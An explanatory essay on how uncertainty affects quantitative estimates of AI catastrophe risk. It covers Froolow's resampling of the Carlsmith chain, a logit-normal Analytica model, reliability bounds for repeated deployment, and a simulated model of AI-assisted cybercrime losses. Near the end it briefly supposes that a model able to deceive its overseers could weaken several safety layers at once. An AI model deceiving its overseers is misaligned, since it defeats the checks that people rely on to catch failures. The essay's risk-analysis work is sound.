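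The estimate falls about twelvefold overall. Starting from the geometric mean of odds for each step, instead of the arithmetic mean, accounts for a factor of 1.9, and summarizing the runs by their geometric mean of odds, instead of their mean, accounts for a factor of six. These averages differ because of uncertainty about the steps, so the simulation does reveal something about the spread of opinion, but it does not show that people who multiplied average probabilities had overlooked a reason to expect less risk.

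The large change in the Drake equation's result came from converting the expected number of civilizations into the probability that there are none. The Carlsmith chain already gives a probability, so it has no such conversion. Froolow omits the conversion when listing three features that made the method of Sandberg and colleagues suitable for the Fermi paradox: the model multiplies conditional probabilities, those probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and one outcome differs enormously from all the others.

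Another reader made this objection by supposing that God tosses a fair coin to decide whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. The risk before the toss is then 18%. Froolow replied that someone might still want to know which of the two risks applied, and weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds as a summary. Which average suits a bet or a decision is a separate question from whether the simulation changed the mean.

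### Mixing answers from different people

The rule for products requires independent factors, and resampling makes them independent by drawing each answer from a randomly chosen person. One reader illustrated the effect with two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% probability, for a product of one in a million, while Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a product of 94%.

Someone who trusts Aida and Bjorn equally, and thinks one of them is right about every step, should average their two products, which gives 47%. The reader contrasted this with 0.4%, which comes from taking the geometric mean of the two products' odds. Mixing Aida's and Bjorn's answers changes the calculation further by creating 64 equally likely combinations. In 62 of them, Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about others. The mean of the 64 products is 2.6%.

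At a second reader's suggestion, Froolow used the survey data to test whether people's answers to different steps were related. If they were unrelated, multiplying each person's own six answers should give much the same distribution as multiplying answers mixed across people.

| Summary | Aida and Bjorn, kept whole | Aida and Bjorn, mixed | Survey, kept whole | Survey, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
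| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.40% | 0.10% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the survey columns would not match perfectly even without correlation. But missing answers are unlikely to explain a mean nearly twice as high. People who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others, and mixing removed that link. The mean of 17.3% is above the Future Fund's 15%.

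Froolow judged that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, a tolerable error when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. The change from 2.3% to 1.6% looks modest, but the geometric mean of odds is a poor way to detect correlation, because for small probabilities it stays close to the ordinary geometric mean, which correlation does not affect. Even for Aida and Bjorn, who disagree as consistently as two people can, mixing lowers the geometric mean of odds by only a factor of four, but the mean by a factor of 18.

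The same weakness affects another of Froolow's checks. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes a version of the model that merges some neighbouring steps, reducing six steps to four and keeping each person's answers to the merged steps together. The geometric mean of odds hardly changed, and Froolow later cited this as evidence that correlation between steps did not affect the main conclusions. But that average barely responds to correlation, so it would hardly change even if the steps were correlated. The share of runs with a very low risk can change with correlation, and it fell somewhat.

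Froolow also calculated the correlations between the answers to each pair of steps and found more than chance would produce, but most involved the question about alignment. A third reader objected that the calculation should use the logarithms of the probabilities, since the model multiplies them, and suspected that a few very optimistic people were pulling the result down.

In reply to this reader, Froolow reported that ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%: five gave one, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. Five people therefore gave 14 of the 19 low answers. If the 19 had been spread randomly across the survey, we would expect about 16 people to have given at least one and about 0.3 to have given three or more, compared with the actual ten and three. Froolow accepted that this was some sign of general optimism among certain respondents but did not think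 it strong enough to overturn the conclusion.

Whether to keep the correlation between a person's answers depends on its cause. If some people choose low numbers for everything by temperament, it makes sense to mix answers from different people. But the correlation may instead reflect how the world works, in which case it makes sense to keep each person's answers together. For example, if AI turns out to be more powerful than expected, people may have more reason to deploy it and also find it harder to contain, so an optimist who is wrong about one step is probably wrong about others too. Both causes may contribute, which would put the mean between 9.65% and 17.3%.

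### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk also conflict with their estimates of the individual steps. The direct estimates had a geometric mean of odds of 23.2%, but when Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the same kind of average was 2.3%, about a tenth as high. Froolow described the responses as consistent based on the 18.7% figure, which comes from averaging the answers for each step before multiplying.

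A few respondents whose six answers multiply to nearly zero probably explain part of the gap, since the mean of the products is 17.3%. Carlsmith's three problems could explain more of it. Respondents may not have properly assumed the earlier steps when judging the later ones, may have avoided high probabilities, or may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the chain. Another reader of the essay suspected that many people answer close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident, which would give almost any long chain a low overall probability.

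Froolow acknowledged that the headline figure of 1.6% is also lower than almost every participant's own estimate of the overall risk. In a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest of 44 answers was 1.9%. Froolow compared this to the Fermi paradox, where most earlier estimates were also too high because people neglected uncertainty. That comparison depends on the Drake result carrying over to a model that produces a probability, and the result does not carry over.

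### Removing the extreme answers

One very low answer lowers the result of every run that includes it. Resampling also spreads the influence of a single pessimist or optimist. Someone who gives an extremely low answer at three steps affects about 7% of the runs, despite making up only 2.4% of the sample.

A reader therefore suggested leaving out the extreme answers, as the forecasting group Samotsvety had done in an estimate of nuclear risk. Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, or about four people at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. It rose even though the trimming was symmetrical, because replacing a 99% answer with 95% hardly changes a product, while replacing 1% with 10% makes it ten times larger.

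Froolow called this an important limitation. Without the extreme answers, only the step about containing a dangerous AI still had answers differing by an order of magnitude or more. The 1.6% figure therefore depends heavily on about four low answers at each step, from a self-selected group of website readers.

There is a case for keeping those answers, because the people who gave them may be right. Froolow also doubted that anyone could know most of the steps to within a factor of ten. Even a clinical trial may find that a cancer drug works 50% better than its rivals with a margin of error that includes no improvement, and it would be odd to claim better knowledge of AI than of a drug after a trial. But the low answers show how far respondents' opinions differ, and four unusual opinions are weak evidence about how low the true value could be.

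How answers of complete certainty are treated matters for the same reason. Froolow changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because odds cannot be calculated for complete certainty. If he had replaced 0% with 0.01% instead, each such answer would have lowered the geometric mean for its step by about 10%, and the geometric mean for the whole product by the same proportion. The arithmetic mean for that step would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points.

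Froolow also ran the simulation with different inputs. With only the experts' answers, or with adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the runs fell below 3%, compared with about half in the main version. When Froolow varied each of Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1%, the output stayed close to the original product. These checks show that the spread in the output comes from the spread in the answers and is not peculiar to one set of respondents, but they do not test whether the answers should be mixed.

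### What the spread represents

Froolow considers the distribution more important than any average, and concludes from it that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but may live in one where it is very high. Froolow therefore recommends that funders prepare for both and spend more on finding out which one we are in. The most informative step to study would be containment, because runs with low and high totals differ more clearly there than at any other step except deliberate misuse.

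Froolow compares this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty. The buyer hears that the annual risk of fire is about 10%, then learns that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and all others 1%. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance, because neither a 50% risk nor a 1% risk calls for the same response as a 10% risk.

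The analogy works because Smith either did the wiring or didn't, and the buyer can check, but the survey contains no such fact. One reader imagined two respondents who both put a risk at 50%. The first thinks it depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which nobody can investigate in advance. The second thinks AI is either easy to align, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Their survey answers would be identical, even though research could help the second respondent a great deal and the first not at all.

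The spread in Froolow's output therefore measures disagreement between people, after the simulation has mixed their answers. It may resemble the uncertainty of a well-informed person, but the survey did not measure that. Just over half of the runs fall below 3%, but nearly all the runs use a combination of answers that no respondent gave. To read that fraction as the probability of living in a low-risk world, one must assume that one respondent is right at each step, that each respondent is equally likely to be that person, and that being right at one step does not change a respondent's chance of being right at the next.

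### Letting alignment come before catastrophe

In a follow-up essay for a later Open Philanthropy contest, Froolow turned from the parameter values in Carlsmith's model to its structure. The model multiplies probabilities without tracking when events happen. Froolow argued that their order matters, because an AI catastrophe cannot happen once researchers have found a reliable way to align AI or something else has destroyed civilization.

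The new model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic. Froolow drew the time each stage takes at random from the survey answers but fixed the step probabilities at their means, to make clear that any change came from the new structure. Because of this, the starting estimate was 9.8%, close to the mean in the first essay rather than its headline figure of 1.6%. Allowing alignment and catastrophe to occur in either order lowered the estimate to 6.7%.

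The race lowers the mean by about a third, because it in effect adds another factor to the chain, a 68% chance that nothing else comes first. It also makes the result depend on the uncertainty about dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that used only those dates would always put the catastrophe first. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come first, and drawing from the full range of dates accounts for them.

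In the model, the risk is about half as high if AGI arrives in 2070 instead of 2024, because researchers have longer to work on alignment. Froolow did not trust the model enough to estimate the value of each year's delay with confidence.

The size of the reduction is doubtful for other reasons. Froolow treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, and assumes that progress is limited by time, when it might be limited by money or expertise. Some of the reduction also comes from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. And the survey answers may already include part of the effect. A respondent who thought AI unlikely to disempower humanity may have been assuming that researchers would solve alignment in time, in which case modelling the race counts that possibility twice.

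Other changes to the structure would raise the estimate. Froolow points out in the first essay that the chain follows only one AGI, although a later system could still cause a catastrophe after the first was contained. If two systems each posed an independent 9.8% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18.6%.

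## An interactive model that separates the median from the mean

In August 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander published an interactive version of the Carlsmith chain, in which readers can change how uncertain each step is and see how the total risk changes. Their accompanying article, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, responds to Froolow's 2022 essay. They found a similar fall in the median risk estimate, but the mean hardly moved, so they concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion.

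Chrisman is the chief technology officer of Lumina, whose software, Analytica, runs both this model and the rebuilt Drake equation discussed earlier. The two models have the same mathematical form, so he and his co-authors had to explain why adding distributions changed the answer about aliens but not about AI.

### From reviewers' answers to curves

Open Philanthropy had asked several reviewers to give their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps. For each step, Martin and colleagues fitted a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers, so the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1-p)), follows a bell curve. This suits a probability better than a lognormal, which allows values above 1. If a step has a median of 65% and its log odds have a standard deviation of 2, about two thirds of the distribution lies between 20% and 93%.

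The user chooses whose medians to start from. The model adds the spread around them, then multiplies independent draws for the six steps. In one graph of the output, half the results fall below about 1% and a tenth exceed 15%.

Martin and colleagues read the first figure as a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%. That reading is hard to accept, since they also give 9.15% as the median among the reviewers. The six draws are independent, so each product represents an invented expert, as in Froolow's resampling. The fitted curves also leave out reviewers who were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown.

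### The median falls and the mean drifts

To separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of different opinions, Martin and colleagues started from Carlsmith's numbers and gave all six steps the same spread, which they gradually increased from zero. The median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean fell very slightly, as the rule for independent factors would suggest.

The mean changes only because the model fixes the median of each step instead of its mean. In a logit-normal distribution, the mean lies between the median and 50%, and it gets closer to 50% as the spread grows. The table shows the results for Carlsmith's numbers, calculated using the settings the article describes.

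| Standard deviation of the log odds | Mean of a step with a median of 65% | Mean of a step with a median of 40% | Mean of the product | Median of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 59% | 44% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Increasing without limit | 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 0% |

The median reaches 0.75% at a standard deviation of about 2.2, where the mean is about 4%. The mean therefore drifts much less than the median falls, though the drift is not negligible. Martin and colleagues attribute this drift to a decrease in the mean of each step. That is true of Carlsmith's four steps above 50%, but the means of his two steps at 40% rise, which partly offsets the decrease. In a chain of six steps with medians of 20%, the mean of the product would rise from 0.006% towards 1.6%.

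This drift comes from the choice of which feature of each curve to hold fixed, so none of it is evidence about AI. When Martin and colleagues held the means fixed instead, the mean of the product did not change.

They also ask why being less sure should make the world safer. If it did, research that narrowed the uncertainty would make catastrophe more likely, even if the research had no effect on AI. The mean does not have this problem. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% has a mean estimate of 5%. Learning which figure is right would move the estimate to 1% or 9%, but the average of those two outcomes is still 5%.

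### Six safeguards instead of six steps

Martin and colleagues offer a test of whether the fall in the median is meaningful. In the Carlsmith chain, catastrophe requires six things to happen. Some writers reverse this structure. The article cites Nate Soares, who lists several things that he thinks must all go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe. In a model like that, more uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely.

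In the earlier example, each of six steps was equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Suppose these are now the probabilities that six safeguards hold, and catastrophe follows if any of them fails. The product is then the chance of survival, with a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.07%. The risk of catastrophe therefore has a mean of 98.4% and a median of 99.93%.

An analyst who used a point estimate of 50% for each safeguard would also have put the risk at 98.4%. Adding the spread raises the median risk here, whereas it lowered the median from 1.6% to 0.07% when the six events were steps towards catastrophe. The analyst is equally ignorant in both cases, yet the median moves in opposite directions, so its movement is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

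Martin and colleagues call this a framing effect, which is slightly misleading. Rewording Carlsmith's six steps as negatives doesn't change the result, even when the probabilities are drawn from distributions. On every draw, the chance of survival is 1 minus the product, so the median chance of survival is 1 minus the median risk. To get the reversal, an analyst has to believe that a single failure is enough for catastrophe, which is a different claim about the world, so the uncertainty is structural.

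A second model can account for most of the mean even when it gets little weight. If an analyst gives 90% weight to the chain of six steps and 10% to the model with six safeguards, the mean risk is 11.3%, seven times the first model's mean, and nearly all of it comes from the second model. The median stays at 0.07%, and would be the same if the second model's risk were 1% or 100%.

Martin and colleagues recommend being uncertain about which structure is right, and suggest building both kinds of model and comparing them. Requiring a fixed list of successes leaves out the possibility that people will muddle through, which many experts consider credible. But a long list of conditions for survival makes more sense if many groups can build dangerous AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Martin and colleagues also propose a shorter chain that merges Carlsmith's first two steps and his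 last three, because every extra step is another chance to overlook a route around it.

Their software includes a simpler allowance for errors in the model. Users can average the chain's probability with estimates based on broader comparisons, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true or what happened to other species when humans became more capable than them, using weights they choose. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended giving these comparisons as much weight as the chain, which is more than the default. The weighted average can be no better than the estimates that go into it, but it at least allows for the possibility that the chain is wrong.

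### Does the median always fall?

More uncertainty can raise the median of a product, so Martin and colleagues are wrong to state that it lowers the median whatever the shape of the distribution. For example, two independent factors might each be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Each has a mean of 0.9. Their product is 1 with probability 0.81, so its mean is 0.81 and its median is 1. If an analyst started with point estimates of 0.9 and then added this uncertainty, the median would rise from 0.81 to 1.

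That example holds the means fixed, but the claim also fails when the medians are fixed, as they are in the Analytica model. Suppose two independent factors each have a 40% chance of being 0.49, a 20% chance of being 0.5 and a 40% chance of being 1. Both medians are 0.5, so the product of the medians is 0.25. But there is a 64% chance that at least one factor is 1, which makes the product at least 0.49, and the median of the product is 0.49.

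If the factors are independent and lognormal, the median of their product equals the product of their medians, so it doesn't move as long as those medians stay the same. It can move when the logarithms of the factors are lopsided. A probability of 65% can fall by a factor of 100 but can't double, so its logarithm has a long tail on the low side. Adding several such logarithms pulls the median of the total below the sum of their medians. Most of Carlsmith's steps have this shape when given a wide logit-normal distribution, which is why the median fell in the Analytica model.

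Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the median can also depend on how large the overall probability is. If uncertainty about independent steps becomes so extreme that each is either certain or impossible, their product is either 1 or 0, and the chance that it is 1 equals the product of their means. The median goes to 0 if that chance is below 50% and to 1 if it is above 50%. For six steps with means of 95%, the chance is 74%, so extreme uncertainty would make the median risk 100%. The median for the Carlsmith chain goes to 0 because the chain's mean is well below 50%.

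### Why the effect is real for aliens

The table compares the AI model with Lumina's version of the Drake equation. Both start from the median of each input.

| | Drake equation | Carlsmith chain |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the input medians | 2,000 civilizations | 5.1% |
| Median of the output | 1.8 civilizations | 0.75% |
| Mean of the output | 27.8 million civilizations | about 4% |
| Question | Is the galaxy otherwise empty? | Will there be a catastrophe? |
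| Answer with point estimates | 0% | 5.1% |
| Answer with distributions | 48% | about 4% |

The medians fall in both models, but the means behave differently because some Drake factors can be very large. The average lifetime of a civilization has a mean more than 500 times its median, while the mean of a step probability cannot exceed 1.

Martin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the different quantities involved in the two questions. The Fermi paradox concerns the probability that N, the number of civilizations, is below 1. This is the share of the distribution below a threshold, and in a multiplicative model more uncertainty moves weight into the lower tail. The AI question concerns the probability of a catastrophe, which is the mean of the distribution over that probability. The weight in the lower tail matters there only through its effect on the mean.

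This is the right answer for these two models, but it depends on more uncertainty lowering the lower part of the distribution, which does not always happen. In Lumina's more detailed version of the Drake model, using distributions made an empty galaxy less likely.

The chance of an empty galaxy and the chance of catastrophe are both means, but the first is the mean of e^(-N), a curved function of the product N, while the second is the mean of the product itself. Jensen's inequality therefore affects only the first. AI estimates should behave like the Drake equation whenever the question depends on a curved function of an uncertain risk.

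### One uncertain risk, faced many times

Repetition produces such a curve. Suppose a company deploys an AI system 100 times, and each deployment has the same unknown probability q of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all 100 is (1-q)^100. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, its average is 1%, and there are two ways to calculate the risk:

- Using the average gives 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%.
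- Averaging over the two possibilities gives half of 1 - 0.98^100, or 43%.

The second is correct. In half the cases there is no danger however often the company deploys the system, and in the other half the risk is 87%. The expected number of catastrophes, if the company could continue after each one, is 1 in both calculations. In the uncertain case those catastrophes are concentrated in fewer possible worlds, just as most civilizations in the Drake model are concentrated in a few galaxies.

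The effect occurs only if the deployments share the same unknown risk. If a separate coin toss before each deployment decided whether its risk was 0 or 2%, the total risk would be 63%, because some of the 100 deployments would almost certainly be dangerous. A flaw in how the system was trained would affect all the deployments, but mistakes by 100 different customers might not be shared in this way.

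Allen Downey discusses a medical version of the problem in *Hazard and Survival*. A patient has been told that their tumour has a 2% chance per year of becoming malignant and asks whether this risk compounds. If every patient faces the same 2%, the risk over five years is 9.6%. Downey points out that the answer changes if 2% is an average over people with different risks. For instance, if a tenth of patients face 20% a year and the rest face nothing, the average five-year risk is 6.7%.

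A similar calculation appears in research on how people and animals value future rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about rewards that may be lost while someone waits for them. If the rate of loss λ is known, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(-λt). If λ is uncertain, each of these curves has to be weighted by the probability of that rate. When λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, the result is exactly

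1/(1 + kt)

which falls far more slowly. With a mean rate of 1% a month, the chance of surviving 100 months is 50%, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 1%. After 1,000 months the figures are 9% and 0.005%. The cases that last that long are mostly those in which the rate was low all along.

### Limits on the lifetime risk

The most thorough treatment comes from engineers who assess safety-critical software. A program that shuts down a reactor either contains a dangerous fault or doesn't, and every emergency it faces tests the same code. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, asked how much an assessor can conclude from the average q alone. If m is the mean of q and the system faces t independent demands, then

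(1 - m)^t ≤ chance of no failure ≤ 1 - m

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is at its lower limit when q is known exactly, which follows from Jensen's inequality, as in the Drake case. It is at its upper limit when the system is either perfect or certain to fail on its first deployment. For 100 deployments with an average risk of 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%, depending only on the distribution of q.

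Strigini and Wright also show that the mean failure probability can rank two systems wrongly. In one example, the first system has a mean of 10% with a wide distribution, and the second has a mean of 5% with a narrow one. The second is safer for a short period, but the first is more likely to survive if there are more than 32 demands. In a more extreme example, a system whose mean failure probability is 100 times higher than another's is almost ten times less likely to fail over 1,000 demands.

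They prove more generally that moving two portions of the probability further apart, while keeping the mean the same, always raises the chance of surviving more than one demand. A larger variance alone doesn't guarantee a higher chance, since two distributions with the same mean and variance can give different chances of survival.

An instruction to "allow for more uncertainty" needs to specify what to hold constant. Strigini and Wright quote a handbook on reactor risk that describes widening an uncertainty distribution as conservative, but if the mean stays fixed, widening lowers the estimated lifetime risk, so an overconfident expert is the safer one to rely on. For the WASH-1400 failure rates, a wider distribution raised the estimated risk because the study had fixed the medians.

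The result applies when the first failure ends everything. If the system carries on after each failure, the expected number of failures is tm, whatever the spread. This distinction matters for the EU's AI Act, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that such a definition leaves open which events the probability covers, and that a small harm per interaction can accumulate over many users. The average rate is enough to predict the total for harms that add up, such as wrongly rejected loan applications, but not to predict the probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

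### What a clean record adds

Surviving repeated exposure is also evidence that the risk is low. In the example with a risk of 0 or 2%, suppose the first 100 deployments pass without a catastrophe. This outcome is certain if the risk is 0 but has a 13% chance if the risk is 2%, so the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 12%. The chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 deployments is then 10%. Someone who was certain from the start that the risk was 1% would still put that chance at 63%.

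The 10% depends on choosing 2% as the alternative to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to avoid such a choice. Their assessor states only how likely q is to fall within certain ranges. Salako and Muhammad then search all the distributions that fit those statements for the one that gives the lowest chance of future success, given the system's record.

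Suppose the assessor is 50% sure that q is practically zero and makes no claim about the other 50%. Before any deployments, the worst case is that failure is certain if q is not practically zero, which makes the risk 50%. After 100 safe deployments, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst case of 17% for the next 100. This occurs when q, if not practically zero, is about 0.9% per deployment. A much higher q would probably have caused a failure by now, while a much lower one would add little risk over the next 100 deployments.

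Both calculations assume that deployments are independent once q is known, and that the next 100 resemble the earlier ones. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can change the answer a lot. The second assumption is harder to defend for AI, because a new model may be more capable than the one with the clean record, in which case its q is a different unknown.

### Monthly limits on AI risk

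One proposal for regulating AI companies already involves repeated exposure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could measure the risk at each company, and gives the example of a rule that each company must keep existential risk below 1% per month. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so an assessor who reports 1% will usually be reporting the mean of a wide distribution.

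Suppose five companies each operate for a year at an average of 1% a month, and the true monthly figure may be either 0 or 2%. The total depends on what the uncertainty is about:

| What assessors know about the monthly risk | Chance of catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 1% at every company | 45% |
| It is 0 or 2%, independently at each company | 43% |
| It is 0 or 2%, and the same at every company | 35% |

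The second case fits better if the unknown is how well a particular company runs its safety work, and the third fits better if it is how hard advanced AI is to control. For one company over one year, the uncertainty hardly matters, since the risk is 11.4% with a known rate and 10.8% with an uncertain one. The gap is large only when the total risk is large, and a regulator that used the average in every case would err toward overestimating the risk.

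*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a limit close to this one as AI becomes more capable. The main unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without that research, so the research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the expected rate of progress, this takes at least 17.2 months of work with all the company's computing power. If a rival's progress allows only 30 months in total, research must be at least 57% as productive as expected for the regulator to keep both promises.

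Gan counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at the lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out, rather than averaging over the possible values. Much like Salako and Muhammad's method, this avoids having to choose a distribution, though the regulator still has to decide what it can rule out.

Uncertainty can affect one of the model's inputs. Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe during full-speed development from the AI Futures Project and converts it into a cumulative hazard of 1.386, using the formula P = 1 - e^(-H), where P is the probability of catastrophe and H is the cumulative hazard. The conversion is exact if H is known. If the 75% includes uncertainty about H, the average hazard must be higher than 1.386, because some of the 25% chance of survival comes from cases where the hazard is low.

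Carlsmith's step probabilities cover the whole period up to 2070, so they already include every deployment before then. An analyst who used the repeated-exposure argument to lower Carlsmith's 5% estimate would be counting the same uncertainty twice. The argument applies only when someone calculates a long-term risk from a risk per month or per deployment.

### Where the average stops being cautious

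Strigini and Wright's lower limit on survival uses the mean risk of the whole system. The limit can fail if an analyst calculates that risk from the means of several components whose uncertainties are linked. The two pumps discussed earlier each fail once in 1,000 starts in nine plants out of ten, and once in ten starts in the tenth. Suppose a plant needs the pumps 100 times and has an accident if both fail at once.

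| Calculation | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Multiply the average failure probabilities of the two pumps | 1.2% |
| Use the average probability that both pumps fail | 9.5% |
| Average over the plants (correct) | 6.3% |

The first calculation understates the risk by a factor of five, and the second overstates it, as the theorem implies. The error from ignoring the link between the pumps is larger than the error from ignoring uncertainty over repeated use, and is in the opposite direction.

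An AI company that relies on several layers of protection is in the same position if one unknown, such as a model's ability to deceive its overseers, could weaken all of them. Multiplying the layers' average failure probabilities could then greatly understate the risk of each deployment. Strigini and Wright found that even with two components, using each one's average failure probability is guaranteed to be cautious only if the uncertainties are independent or the system is too unreliable for most practical uses.

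## Simulated losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

The models of AI catastrophe in the last two sections output a probability. A study led by SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, instead estimates an annual loss in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model has the form

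expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a chain of step probabilities and cannot exceed 1, but the other three factors have no natural upper limit, which makes rare cases more important. An overlooked possibility with a 1% chance of being true can add at most one percentage point to a probability of catastrophe, but any amount to an expected loss.

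### From an expert's range to a curve

Murray and colleagues wanted to know how each factor would change as AI improved. They measured AI capability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to break into a small company if it used an AI that could do every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers as a group and could then revise them.

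According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, doing this for one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five invented experts. The model also answered the questions for the first scenario so that its answers could be compared with the humans' answers.

A program then fits a curve to each answer, treating the best guess as the mode, or most probable value. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. Quantities get a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. If the mode is m, its mean is

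(a + 4m + b) / 6

and the program chooses a and b to match the expert's range. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain that they wanted a single flexible family of curves that excludes impossible values. The price is that each fitted curve has a maximum, even when the quantity it describes does not.

Each draw in the simulation is a possible value of the expected annual loss, so the curves show uncertainty about that average. Actual losses would also vary from year to year.

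### Keeping one expert's answers together

For each draw, the simulation picks an expert at random, takes a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. The combined draws form a mixture that gives each expert equal weight. An expert who expects both more attackers and more damage therefore contributes draws in which both are high. This method avoids an error in Froolow's simulation, which drew each answer from a different person and so nearly halved the mean.

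The method doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the draws from one expert's curves are still independent of each other. An expert who has underestimated how much AI helps criminals has probably underestimated several factors at once.

Each scenario has a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which and gives each a probability distribution. The benchmark scores are at the top, and entering a different score changes the distributions of all the factors that depend on it. If the score is uncertain, those factors rise and fall together. The network can also represent steps for which either of two techniques is enough.

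Once the scores are fixed, most of the calculation is multiplication. The network has no link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt attacks that are more likely to work. Adding that link would raise the mean.

### A ransomware scenario without AI

The human experts worked on a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people, each group with about $1 million in resources, attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups break in through flaws in public-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The baseline estimates, for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help, come from incident reports and industry surveys.

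| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
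| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The most likely values for the nine steps multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would therefore succeed 128 times, and at about $0.8 million per success, the annual loss would be $102 million.

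According to the paper, this figure comes from multiplying the modes together, not from a simulation. The modes of lopsided curves can be far from their means. A PERT curve with a mode of 10 groups and a 95th percentile of 40 has a mean of about 18. Similar curves for the other quantities have means of about 260 attempts and $1 million in damage. The mean probability of success is lower than the best guess, at about 5%, because the ranges for several steps extend further below their best guesses than above them. Together these means give an expected loss of about $250 million. This higher figure is the mean implied by the same ranges, so it isn't evidence that attacks are more damaging than the paper assumed.

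### The same scenario with AI

The paper models two levels of AI capability. "Current" refers to the best systems of October 2025, and "saturated" to an AI that can do even the hardest of the paper's benchmark tasks. The table gives the most likely value of each quantity, with its 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The figures for both AI levels come from 100,000 draws using the simulated experts.

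| | Baseline | Current | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 6.4%, by multiplication | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65 million (0.3 to 1.5) | $0.70 million (0.28 to 1.84) | $0.76 million (0.38 to 1.53) |
| Annual loss | $102 million, by multiplication | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

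The two figures in the bottom row are calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that current AI makes almost no difference. The $102 million is a product of modes, while the $103 million is the mode of a simulated product. At the current level, the most likely values of the nine steps multiply to 11%, but the most likely value of their simulated product is 1.6%. Murray and colleagues warn that combining modes directly is statistically unsound.

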